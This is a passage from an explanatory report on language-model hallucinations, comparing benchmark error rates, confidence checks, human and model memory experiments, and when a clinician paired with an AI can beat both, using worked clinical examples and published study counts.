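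Researchers test what a model has stored in its weights with closed-book questions, which it must answer without documents or web search. In November 2025, Jackson, Keating and colleagues gave 36 models 6,000 specialist questions on law, health, software and other professional fields, and told them to answer only if confident (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each.

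GPT-5 and Grok 4 had "hallucination rates" of 81% and 64%, but these are shares of only the questions that each model did not answer correctly. As a share of all questions, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% and Grok 4 to about 39%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 answered slightly fewer correctly, 36%, but only about 31% wrongly, and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining third. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth.

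The website Live in the Future reports hallucination rates on the same benchmark for 2026 models, including 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand and should be treated with caution. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, and its hallucination rate applies only to the other 43%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, or about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. The site puts this ratio at about 1.5 because it divides 86% by 57%. If the questions are comparable, GPT-5.5 states fewer falsehoods than GPT-5 did, even though its hallucination rate is higher.

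*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested models without search in September 2025 on a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 55.6 out of 100. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

That score partly reflects how Haas and colleagues chose the questions. When they picked one of several similar questions, they preferred one that three leading models had all got wrong. Gemini's score rose to 58.4 after they corrected faulty questions and answers, then fell to 55.6 after they removed 73 questions that the leading models had all answered correctly.

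### Errors with a text or a search engine

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models separately on answering closed-book questions, answering from a supplied document, and answering questions with web search. The table gives the percentage of accurate responses for six of the models in December 2025. Developers have since released newer models.

| Model | Closed-book | Supplied document | With search |
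| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 74.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok 4 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6 | 62.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 58.3 | 67.9 |

A model that declines to answer also fails to score, so the missing percentages include declined questions as well as false statements. Declined questions may partly explain Claude's low closed-book figure.

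Being good at one task does not guarantee being good at another. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on closed-book questions and with search, but worse with a supplied document. For the doctor's half-page summary the middle column matters most, and no model in it reached 75%. (The tasks there vary a good deal, so this isn't an error rate for medical summaries.)

A fourth test used questions about images and scored separately whether responses included the essential facts and whether they avoided contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on including facts (68% to 60%), while GPT-5 scored higher on avoiding contradictions (65% to 57%). The two models thus tended towards different errors, much like Schacter's sins of omission and commission. A response had to pass both checks to count as accurate, and each model's responses did so less than half the time.

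The most obvious remedy for facts missing from the weights is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers using passages from a search. If a person's birthday is missing from the weights, the model may be able to copy it from one of those passages. But the search can miss the right page or return one about somebody else with the same name, and the model can misread a good page or mix it with a guess. The single accuracy figure for search covers all of these errors, so we can't tell from it which is most common.

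GPT-5 mini's rise from 16% to 68% also doesn't measure the effect of search, because the two tests used different questions. It does suggest that a model with little stored knowledge can be useful when it can look things up. Jackson and colleagues add that a model still needs some knowledge to search well, such as what an acronym stands for. When a search finds nothing, the model has the same incentive to guess as it would without search.

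### Stated confidence and repeated answers

A user who cannot check an answer might ask the model how sure it is. According to Kalai and colleagues, base models are often well calibrated, but later training can make their calibration worse. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it much less closely afterwards.

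In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer each of nearly 1,900 questions 20 times and rate its confidence each time. They then adjusted the ratings to fit the model's actual accuracy. The adjusted ratings were still distributed similarly for right and wrong answers, so they distinguished poorly between the two.

The Brier score measures the quality of the ratings as the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. The adjusted ratings scored 0.174. The model was right on about 69% of the main test questions, so a constant confidence of 69% would have scored about 0.21. The ratings contained some information about which answers were wrong, but not much.

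Another approach ignores what the model states about its confidence and looks at whether it gives the same answer again. Because the software can draw each token at random, the same question can produce different answers. Semantic entropy measures how much they differ in meaning. A program groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "3 July" and "the third of July" count as one, and calculates:

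H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten of 20 answers give one date and two other dates get five each, H is 1.5 bits. If all 20 differ, it is about 4.3, and if all 20 agree, it is 0. Xu and colleagues tried a version of this too, but the model's own ratings predicted its accuracy slightly better once adjusted.

The experiment in *Nature* used a simpler check. Four models each answered the SimpleQA questions twice, at their default settings, and then judged whether their own two answers were consistent. If they were, the model kept its first answer, and otherwise it gave no answer. The table shows the results before and after the check, with the figures for wrong and missing answers calculated from the published scores.

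| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

Answering twice removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and about a third for Claude. It also removed some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell, which would give a developer competing on accuracy a reason not to use the check. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, the models scored higher with the check than without it at every penalty tested. Without the check, all four models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose, but they still scored below zero when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

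Many of the errors that survived the check were probably ones the model makes consistently. Repetition can expose the invented birthday because the model is likely to give different dates. It often misses an error that the weights make highly probable. If a model gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time, 20 attempts will all agree in about two cases out of three (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). Asking again gives a better estimate of how often the model gives an answer, but no new evidence about whether the answer is true, because every attempt relies on the same weights.

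People who use the same model are likely to get the same errors, because every copy has identical weights. If a model tends to give a wrong dose, every clinic that asks about it is likely to get that dose, whereas doctors who rely on their own memories tend to forget different things about different patients. Two doctors who compare the model's answers may take a match as confirmation, even though both answers came from the same source. Asking a different model helps only where its errors differ from the first model's.

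### From benchmarks to ordinary use

Like the memory experiments, benchmarks measure error rates only in situations that researchers chose, and benchmark developers mostly chose hard questions. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that many users had shown interest in, then picked the least common topics and kept questions that were difficult for other models. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 76% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers to ordinary questions are wrong, because the test leaves out easy questions, such as those about capital cities, that a model may almost never get wrong.

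Ordinary use can also be harder than the tests. Closed-book benchmarks need questions with one short, stable answer so that a program can mark them. In ordinary use, questions may be vague or rest on a false assumption, and answers are often long. One invented detail in a page of accurate text can matter a great deal or not at all, but benchmarks that count answers as right or wrong treat all errors as equally serious.

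The marking is also imperfect, since other language models do most of it. In the FACTS image test, human raters confirmed a contradiction in only about 63% of the responses where the automated judge had marked one. Such errors may matter little when ranking models, but they make the absolute percentages less certain.

Finally, benchmarks contain nothing about the doctor's patient, and a closed-book score is almost no help in predicting whether a model will find the allergy in his file. A test on supplied documents is closer to that task, but its documents may be tidier than a medical file with years of copied notes, and may not include a file that mentions penicillin only in a scanned letter from 2009.

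## Memory tests given to both people and language models

Several research teams have tested whether language models' errors resemble people's, which benchmarks that count errors don't measure. They gave the models memory tests that psychologists devised for people. Two teams used the DRM word lists, which lead people to "remember" a missing word such as *chair*, and reached opposite conclusions.

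### Two results on the missing word

Cao and colleagues (2025, since revised) report that language models, like people, are susceptible to these false memories. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2026), De Langis, Park and colleagues mostly measured how much models can hold and manipulate at once. A 2025 draft of that paper, under a different title, also covered the DRM lists. In that test, the larger models did not accept the missing words, whereas people accept them about 70% of the time. The published version omits the DRM test, so this result deserves less weight than the rest.

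Cao and colleagues used word lists from Roediger and McDermott. They told each model to act as a participant in a memory experiment and gave it eight lists of 15 words to study. The model then labelled 48 test words as old or new. It had studied half of them. The rest were the missing words from all twelve lists in the pool and some ordinary words from the four lists it had not seen.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted all the studied words, 11.4% of the missing words, and 5.3% of the other new words. Roediger and McDermott's students accepted between 72% and 84% of the missing words. The model averaged about one accepted missing word per test, so a single word that it accepted in nearly every test could account for most of the effect.

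Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected all the missing words. Each took the test only once per condition, and rejecting eight out of eight is compatible with a true error rate as high as 31%, but not with the human rate of 72%. A model with the human rate would reject all eight about once in 26,000 tests, assuming it judged each word independently.

Based on these numbers, the two teams hardly disagree about what models do. Cao and colleagues treat any rate above the 5.3% as similar to people's, whereas the draft compared models with the human rate. By the draft's standard, none of the three models in Cao and colleagues' study has a human-like false memory for words.

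Differences between the studies don't explain much more. Model size alone can't explain the results, because the two small models made no such errors and GPT-4.1, presumably far larger, made a few. Some of the 11.4% could be due to the wording of the prompt. Cao and colleagues used one DRM prompt for all three models, while de Langis and colleagues wrote 30 versions of the prompt for each task in their published study and found that scores on the harder tasks varied a lot between versions. The lists are also famous and have been in print since 1995, so a model trained on them may have learned that *chair* is the trick word, which would make its error rate too low.

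A more basic difference is that the students heard the words once and could not go back to them, while GPT-4.1 had all 120 words in its context as it answered. In one condition Cao and colleagues made the model do arithmetic before the test, and it still recognised every studied word. Arithmetic can make a student forget a word, but for a model it only adds text after the list. A fairer comparison would let the students keep a printed list, and then hardly anyone would claim to have seen *chair* on it. This also fits fuzzy-trace theory, since the model still has the exact words and doesn't need to rely on the gist.

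### Familiar parts in a new pair

A model can still make errors when the material is in its context. Cao and colleagues found a much larger error when they tested facts instead of single words.

Suppose someone learns that the baker is in the library and the lawyer is in the park. The question "Is the baker in the park?" is then harder to answer than a question about a person who wasn't in the learned facts, because the baker and the park are both familiar and only the combination is new. Psychologists call the number of learned facts involving a person or place its fan. People become slower and often less accurate as the fan grows, which is called the fan effect.

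With 32 facts to study, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 91.5% when each person and place appeared in two facts instead of one. Cao and colleagues then raised the fan, the number of facts that share an item, as far as 20, using invented codes for objects and locations. Each of five runs had 980 studied pairs and 980 recombined ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 97% of the studied pairs at a fan of 1 and 99% at a fan of 20. Over the same range, the share of recombined pairs it wrongly accepted rose from 17% to 53%.

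The human data look partly similar. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, which Cao and colleagues use for comparison, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the fan went from 1 to 4, while correct acceptances did not fall consistently. In an older experiment by Wickelgren and Corbett, false acceptances rose from 3% to 7%, but correct acceptances also fell from 98% to 90%.

The model's pattern is awkward for one well-known explanation of the human effect. ACT-R, a computational theory of human thinking, treats a cue's power to bring back a fact as limited, so that a cue with many facts attached helps each of them less:

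S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

S_ji is the strength of the link from cue j to fact i, and S is the maximum strength. Increasing the fan from 1 to 20 lowers the strength of each link by ln 20, or about 3, so the evidence for studied pairs should weaken.

Cao and colleagues checked this with the model's probabilities, using the logarithm of P(old)/P(new) to measure the evidence that a pair was old. For studied pairs, the average rose from 6.6 to 8.3. For recombined pairs, it rose from −4.7 (odds of about 110 to 1 against "old") to roughly 0 (even odds). This fits a rival account called global matching, in which memory compares a question with everything learned and adds up the matches. The baker and the park each match several facts, and the total can look like a memory of the pair. Cao and colleagues have not yet compared how well the two theories fit the data.

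Some of the change may come from the model becoming more willing to answer "old" to any item. Its correct and false acceptances both rose with the fan, and d′, a statistic meant to measure discrimination separately from this bias, did not fall steadily. There is stronger evidence that discrimination worsened over the course of the test. As earlier questions filled the context, false acceptances rose from 13% in the first stretch to 65% in the last, and d′ fell from 2.83 to 1.92.

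This result is more relevant to the doctor's summary than the word lists are. If a patient's file records a rash from penicillin and nausea from codeine, then "penicillin (nausea)" is a recombination, but a quick check that the summary's words appear in the file would miss it. Real files contain fewer near-identical facts than the experiment did, and their contents are meaningful, so we shouldn't expect an error rate of 53%.

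### List length, position and nonsense words

GPT-4.1's accuracy on a recognition test slipped unevenly as the study list grew from 32 to 40 facts. Cao and colleagues also count this as a similarity to people, who recall a smaller share of longer lists. But the decline differs from how people perform on recognition tests, where, as they note, list length has little or no effect once experimenters control the delay and people's attention.

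People recall the first and last words of a list best. GPT-4.1 showed no such position effect on lists of twelve words, but it recognised every word, so no effect could have appeared. Position also affects people less in recognition than in recall. According to earlier research cited by Cao and colleagues, models use information in the middle of much longer inputs less well.

When Cao and colleagues replaced people and places with random strings such as "s3mc01m", the model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 96.8%. They count this small drop as a difference from people, who remember words clearly better than nonwords. As in people, though, the model made fewer correct acceptances and more false ones.

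### Holding digits and using them

Digit span is the number of digits a person can repeat after hearing or seeing them once, about seven in order and about five in reverse. De Langis and colleagues gave a digit span test and several other tests to six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The human figures in the table are rough because they come from separate published studies.

| Task | Models correct | People correct |
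| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat 50 digits in order | 99–100% | about 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | about 0% |
| Remember words while judging whether sentences make sense | 66–98% | 48% |
| Sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning | 12–32% | 77% |
| Respond to the middle letter when its neighbours call for another response | 40–60% | 93–96% |

The models were far better than people at repeating what they were given, but worse when they had to ignore part of it or notice that a rule had changed. Explicit hints about strategy raised the best card-sorting score only to 52%. On the middle-letter task, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to write out its reasoning got 91% right, up from 47%. However, such models often produced thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person half a second.

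People have to keep digits in mind to repeat or reverse them, but a model doesn't, because the digits stay in its context. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* adds that items can interfere with one another while they are being rearranged, so even perfect storage may not remove every limit. Interference may therefore make reversal hard for both people and models, or models may just have had little practice at it.

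*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) tests 17 models without letting them rely on the context for what they need to remember. Its three tests, including a number-guessing game, require a model to maintain something that does not appear anywhere in the text. The paper concludes that the models lack human-like working memory. A person can think of a number and keep it secret for a minute, but a model that has not written its number down may not have settled on one.

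### Making a model forget

Some researchers want models with worse memories so that they can simulate people more accurately. For example, a developer might test a tutoring program on simulated students, but a simulated student who remembers every word of a lesson would poorly predict what real students remember. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were close to perfect on all ten. They could repeat 20 digits, whereas the people averaged 6.88.

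To compare the two groups, Wang and colleagues measured how far apart their scores were spread:

humanlikeness = 1 − W₁

W₁ is the area between the two cumulative distributions of scores, with the possible scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If every person recalled 7 digits out of a possible 20 and every model recalled all 20, W₁ would be 13/20, or 0.65, and humanlikeness would be 0.35.

Telling a model to imitate a person with a limited memory mostly didn't make it more human-like, and in a task about who lives in which city it made GPT-5.4 less so. Showing GPT-5.4 real people's answers helped when they came from the same task, but not when they came from a different memory task. Actually limiting the information a model could use worked better. Wang and colleagues made each model write its notes into four labelled slots, about the number of items people can hold in mind, and then answer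 from the notes alone. This raised the digit-span score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, by 0.61. The gains were less reliable for stories and factual passages.

Even then, the models' errors differed from people's. When people got a sequence wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time. Models that were only told to imitate a forgetful person did so 87% of the time, because they tended to reproduce the whole sequence with one or two digits changed. Models with four slots often stopped early, giving 31034 for 31034131. After one wrong digit, the chance that the next was also wrong was 71% for people, 56% for the instructed models and 94% for the models with slots. Humanlikeness doesn't reflect these differences because it depends only on how many digits each participant got right.

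The same problem makes the simulated students less useful. In a trial with 100 people reading short biographies, unmodified frontier models predicted that readers would answer every question correctly. The best four-slot model was about 65% accurate at picking which of two texts people would remember better, compared with 50% for guessing.

Models do somewhat better when asked only to predict what people will find memorable. Ulakci et al. (2025), in *Towards a psychology of machines*, gave GPT-4 confusing sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", each after an opening sentence that either fit or didn't, and asked it to rate how memorable the confusing sentences were. Its ratings corresponded to how well 85 people later recognised them. This task did not test GPT-4's own memory. Human writing contains many clues about what people find easy to follow, and a model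 can learn from them without forgetting as people do.

### The list in the context and the fact in the weights

In nearly all these experiments, the material to remember was in the model's context, or in notes the model had just made from it. Most factual hallucinations, such as the wrong birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, come from the model's weights. We therefore can't use GPT-4.1's 11.4% or a perfect digit span to estimate how often a model invents a birthday.

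The students in the DRM experiments were in some ways more like DeepSeek-V3 than like GPT-4.1 with its list, because they had to answer from memory. Researchers could put a model in the same situation by training it on some lists, taking the lists away and then asking which words had been on them, but none of the experiments above tried this. If the model confidently accepted *sleep* at something like the human rate, that would be much better evidence of a shared weakness.

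These tests are more informative about unfaithful summaries, in which the model gets something wrong even though the right answer was in its context. They suggest checking such summaries more for true details that have been combined incorrectly than for words that fit the theme but weren't in the source.

### Whether models "confabulate"

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that language models confabulate just as people do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the models, replies that a surface resemblance to people doesn't excuse the models' errors.

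Hinton's comparison is reasonable at a general level, since a witness like John Dean and a language model can both produce a fluent, detailed account that is false. The similarity in the fan experiment is more specific, since both people and GPT-4.1 accept new combinations of familiar parts more often as the fan grows.

The tests don't support the stronger claim that models misremember in the way people do. A DRM list that misleads most students barely affects a model that can still read it, and models made to forget as much as people do still forget in different patterns. Even a perfect match in behaviour wouldn't establish that the mechanism is the same, because, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, theories with incompatible assumptions can predict the same memory effects.

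Marcus is also right that human memory errors don't excuse similar errors by AI. Hospitals keep written files largely because doctors and patients misremember. A tired doctor might also invent an allergy, but that doesn't make the error more acceptable in an AI summary.

Clinicians also object to the terms used for AI errors. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room, and a language model has no senses. Smith and colleagues (2023) preferred "confabulation" for this reason in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* But in clinical use that word describes a symptom, usually of brain damage or disease, whereas a model that states a falsehood is working normally. The clinical definition also specifies that the patient does not intend to deceive, which assumes that the patient is capable of such an intention.

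The term "confabulation" fits the invented birthday fairly well, because the model filled a gap in what it had learned with something plausible. It fits the penicillin case badly, because there was no gap to fill if the file lists the allergy and the summary has "none".

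## When two fallible judges can beat the better one

Suppose again that a doctor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and an AI answers 80 correctly. How well they could do together depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. If the AI is right on all 70 questions the doctor gets right, plus ten others, someone choosing between their answers could get at most 80 right. If they are never wrong on the same question, someone who always chose the correct answer would get all 100. In the earlier example, both were wrong on 8 questions, so the maximum was 92.

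In each example, the maximum accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, which is the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. The opportunity is 0, 20 and 12 percentage points in the three examples. People can improve without using any of it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that in many studies, people did better with an AI mainly because the AI was more accurate than they were, so they could have improved just by always following it.

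### Eight ways a case can end

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what a pair has to do to beat both of its members. They give each case a three-digit code for the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The last column of the table applies the codes to the doctor, who got 76 questions right with the AI's advice.

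| Code | What happened | Doctor's 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | Both were wrong, and so was the final decision | 8 |
| 001 | Both were wrong, but the final decision was right | 0 |
| 010 | The person kept a wrong answer against right advice | 10 |
| 011 | The person gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 12 |
| 100 | The person gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 6 |
| 101 | The person kept a right answer against wrong advice | 6 |
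| 110 | Both were right, but the final decision was wrong | 0 |
| 111 | Both were right, and so was the final decision | 58 |

The final decision is right in the four codes that end in 1, and the AI is right in the four with 1 in the middle:

Pr(final right) = Pr(001) + Pr(011) + Pr(101) + Pr(111)

Pr(AI right) = Pr(010) + Pr(011) + Pr(110) + Pr(111)

Both sums contain 011 and 111, which cancel. The pair therefore beats the AI when:

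Pr(101) + Pr(001) > Pr(010) + Pr(110)

The same subtraction with the four codes that begin with 1 gives the condition for beating the person:

Pr(011) + Pr(001) > Pr(100) + Pr(110)

Complementarity requires both conditions. With yes-or-no questions, 001 and 110 occur only when the final decision differs from an answer the person and the AI shared. If that never happens, the conditions reduce to Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100). So the person must be right more than half the time both when she overrides the AI and when she switches to its answer.

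The doctor passes the test on switching, by 12 to 6, but fails the one on overriding, by 6 to 10. Her final score is 76, which is the AI's 80 plus 6 for the errors she caught, minus 10 for the errors she introduced. Beating the more accurate judge is the harder test, since a pair that does so also beats the other judge.

Overriding a more accurate AI successfully is difficult. The doctor and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 22 of them, so if she overrode it at random, she would be right only 35% of the time. To beat the AI's accuracy, she has to identify the cases where she is more likely to be right than wrong.

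Campagner and colleagues also show that complementarity is not the same as "appropriate reliance", which they define as accepting right advice more often than rejecting it, and rejecting wrong advice more often than accepting it. If the doctor had kept 7 of her 12 correct answers instead of 6, she would have accepted the AI's right advice on 12 of 22 questions and rejected its wrong advice on 7 of 12. Her reliance would be appropriate by this definition, but she would score 77, still below the AI's 80.

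### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the codes to seven earlier studies of doctors and other clinicians. In each, the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The spinal X-ray and colorectal studies used a real AI system, while researchers simulated the advice in the other five. Each pair of counts in the table shows right decisions first and wrong ones second.

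| Study | Overrode the AI (right / wrong) | Switched to the AI (right / wrong) | Person | AI | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | 78% | 81% | 80% |
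| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The last three studies achieved complementarity and the first four did not, although all seven improved on the person alone.

In the knee study, 12 radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans. They correctly overrode the AI 202 times and wrongly overrode it 238 times. They also changed an answer they shared with the AI 12 times, and 11 of those changes were mistakes. Adding these changes makes the two sides of the first condition 203 and 249. Out of 1,548 answers, the radiologists therefore got 46 fewer right than the AI, but 15 more than they had in their own first answers.

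In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of lesions. When they overrode the AI, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. They were more accurate than the AI to begin with, so it was harder for them to gain by switching to its answers, but they did. Their switches corrected 827 mistakes and introduced 540. When they had first agreed with the AI and then changed their answer, they corrected another 245 mistakes and introduced 173. Altogether, the endoscopists gained 359 right answers out of 10,580, or about 3.4 percentage points over working alone.

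Clinicians in the two studies had almost the same opportunity to improve on the AI's readings, since they were right and the AI was wrong on 14.4% of the knee readings and 14.1% of the colorectal ones. The results differed because the clinicians responded differently when they disagreed with the AI.

Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the four failures a "dominance trap", suggesting that a strong AI can weaken people's habit of correcting it. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in all four, but the counts don't fit that explanation very well. When the AI's advice was wrong, the radiologists gave up only 21 of their 223 right answers, but when it was right, they kept 238 of their 284 wrong ones. In the other three failures, too, clinicians kept a wrong answer against right advice at least five times as often as they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. The clinicians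 relied on the AI too little much more than too much. They often overrode it, but could not tell well enough when it was wrong. The studies also didn't vary the AI's accuracy while keeping everything else the same, so they can't show that its strength caused the failures.

The successes also call for some caution. In the ulcerative colitis study, 37 of the 70 right answers that the clinicians gained over working alone came from changing an answer that matched the AI's. The AI's advice is unlikely to have prompted those changes. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a second look at the case, and the codes can't separate that from the effect of the advice.

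The X-ray study has the largest gain, 9 percentage points, but the weakest documentation. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 images would produce 84 readings, but the counts add up to 288, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The knee and heart counts are also larger than expected from the study designs. In the small-bowel study, correct overrides fell short by only 14, so a few different decisions could have changed the result.

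### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed when people should override a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema this week. A psychologist who learns that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for the injury.

A broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction because it is easy to verify and almost settles the question by itself. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have evidence this clear, and so can rarely justify setting aside a valid statistical prediction. Overriding therefore isn't justified just because broken legs exist. In the codes, acting on a real broken leg is a 101, and acting on an imaginary one is a 010. The radiologists in the knee study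 had 202 cases of the first kind and 238 of the second.

Memory errors make this harder. Suppose the AI summary lists a penicillin allergy, but the doctor remembers the patient telling her that a later test had ruled it out. If he did tell her, this is a broken-leg case, and the summary is out of date. If a different patient told her, her memory is false, but it gives her the same reason to override the summary. Unlike a plaster cast, the conversation may have left nothing she can check.

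### Fixed weights and varying weights

Instead of deciding when to override, a hospital could give the person's judgement and the AI's fixed weights, such as half each. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (*Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, 2022) prove that under certain assumptions this can never produce complementarity. They divide cases into types and assume that for each type, the combined error lies between the person's error and the AI's. With fixed weights, the overall average error must then also lie between the person's average and the AI's, so it can't be lower than both.

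The weight given to each judge has to change with the type of case. In one example, doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. There are two equally common types of patient, and errors are measured in grades.

| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Combined error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
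| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The combined error of 0.45 is lower than the algorithm's 0.50. A fixed weight of 50% would give 0.625, halfway between the doctor's error and the algorithm's. The weights in the table aren't even very good, since they give a quarter of each decision to whichever judge is worse in that case.

Donahue and colleagues also give a general condition. When the algorithm has the lower average error, complementarity requires:

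(H − A) × mean(w) < Cov(w, a − h)

Here h and a are the person's and the algorithm's errors on each type of case, H and A are their averages, and w is the weight on the person. The covariance is large when the person gets more weight on the cases where the algorithm does relatively badly. With the table's numbers, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175. The difference, 0.05, is the gain over the algorithm.

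If the errors were less uneven, the same weights would not beat the better judge. With errors of 1.00 and 0.50 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm, the averages stay the same, but the covariance drops to 0.10 and the combined error is 0.525. If one judge is at least as good on every type of case, complementarity is impossible under these assumptions, whatever the weights. It is still possible if both do worse on the same cases, such as blurred images, as long as one does much worse than the other.

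This kind of complementarity leaves some patients worse off. In the table, the error on type 2 patients is 0.35 for the doctor alone and 0.46 for the pair. Donahue and colleagues prove that the pair must do no better than the person alone on at least one type of case. If the pair did better on every type, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on every type, and then the pair could not beat the algorithm.

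These results assume that the combined error lies between the two separate ones, which is often false when people average numbers. If a patient weighs 70 kg and the doctor guesses 66 and the AI 76, their average of 71 is closer than either guess because the errors partly cancel. When neither judge tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, a plain average has a lower expected squared error than the better judge as long as the other judge's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large (exactly √3). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit drops to about 1.3. Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged this way, so when the judges disagree, somebody still has to decide whom to follow.

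### Why confidence is not enough

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the natural rule of following whoever is more confident can be worse than following either judge alone, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

A small example, built by the method of their proof, shows how. It has 32 patients:

| Patients | AI's probability of disease | Doctor's probability of disease | Truth |
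| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 90% | 100% | Ill |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Healthy |
| 2 | 100% | 40% | Ill |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. Of the 30 patients to whom the AI gives 90%, 27 are ill, and of the 5 to whom the doctor gives 40%, 2 are ill. But the AI's 90% is accurate only on average, and it is no guide for the patients the doctor is unsure about. On the three patients in the middle row, the AI is more confident than the doctor and wrong every time.

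Following the more confident judge gives 29 right answers, the same as the AI alone, while the doctor alone gets 30. If we add 32 more patients with the doctor's and the AI's probabilities exchanged, each judge alone gets 59 of the 64 right, and following the more confident judge gets 58.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, including averaging them. If a rule is guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate judge, it must in effect always follow the same judge. The one exception is when a judge gives a probability of 0% or 100%. A calibrated judge is never wrong in those cases, so following them is always safe. One party could make all the decisions by default, with the other stepping in only when certain, which is much like Meehl's advice about broken legs. Even 95% confidence isn't enough for a guarantee. People who feel certain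 can also be wrong, like the students who were "sure" they had heard words that nobody had read to them.

Peng and colleagues show only that no rule that depends solely on the judges' accuracy can be safe in every possible situation. A rule that sometimes fails may still work well on the cases a particular clinic sees, so Campagner and colleagues overstate the theorem when they cite it as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for such rules. The proof also doesn't cover questions with more than two answers, or other ways of scoring. For example, if the pair reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging the two judges' probabilities never does worse than the worse judge.

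Records of past patients like these would show how the two judges behave together. They would show that when one judge gives 90% and the other 40%, the patient is healthy. Adding an instruction to call these patients healthy would get all 64 patients right. Machine-learning researchers use such records to build routing rules for choosing, case by case, between the person's answer and the AI's. Other methods rely on judges making independent errors, as in the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. A hospital can collect records, but it can't simply assume that its doctors' errors are independent of the AI's.

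### How much the errors overlap

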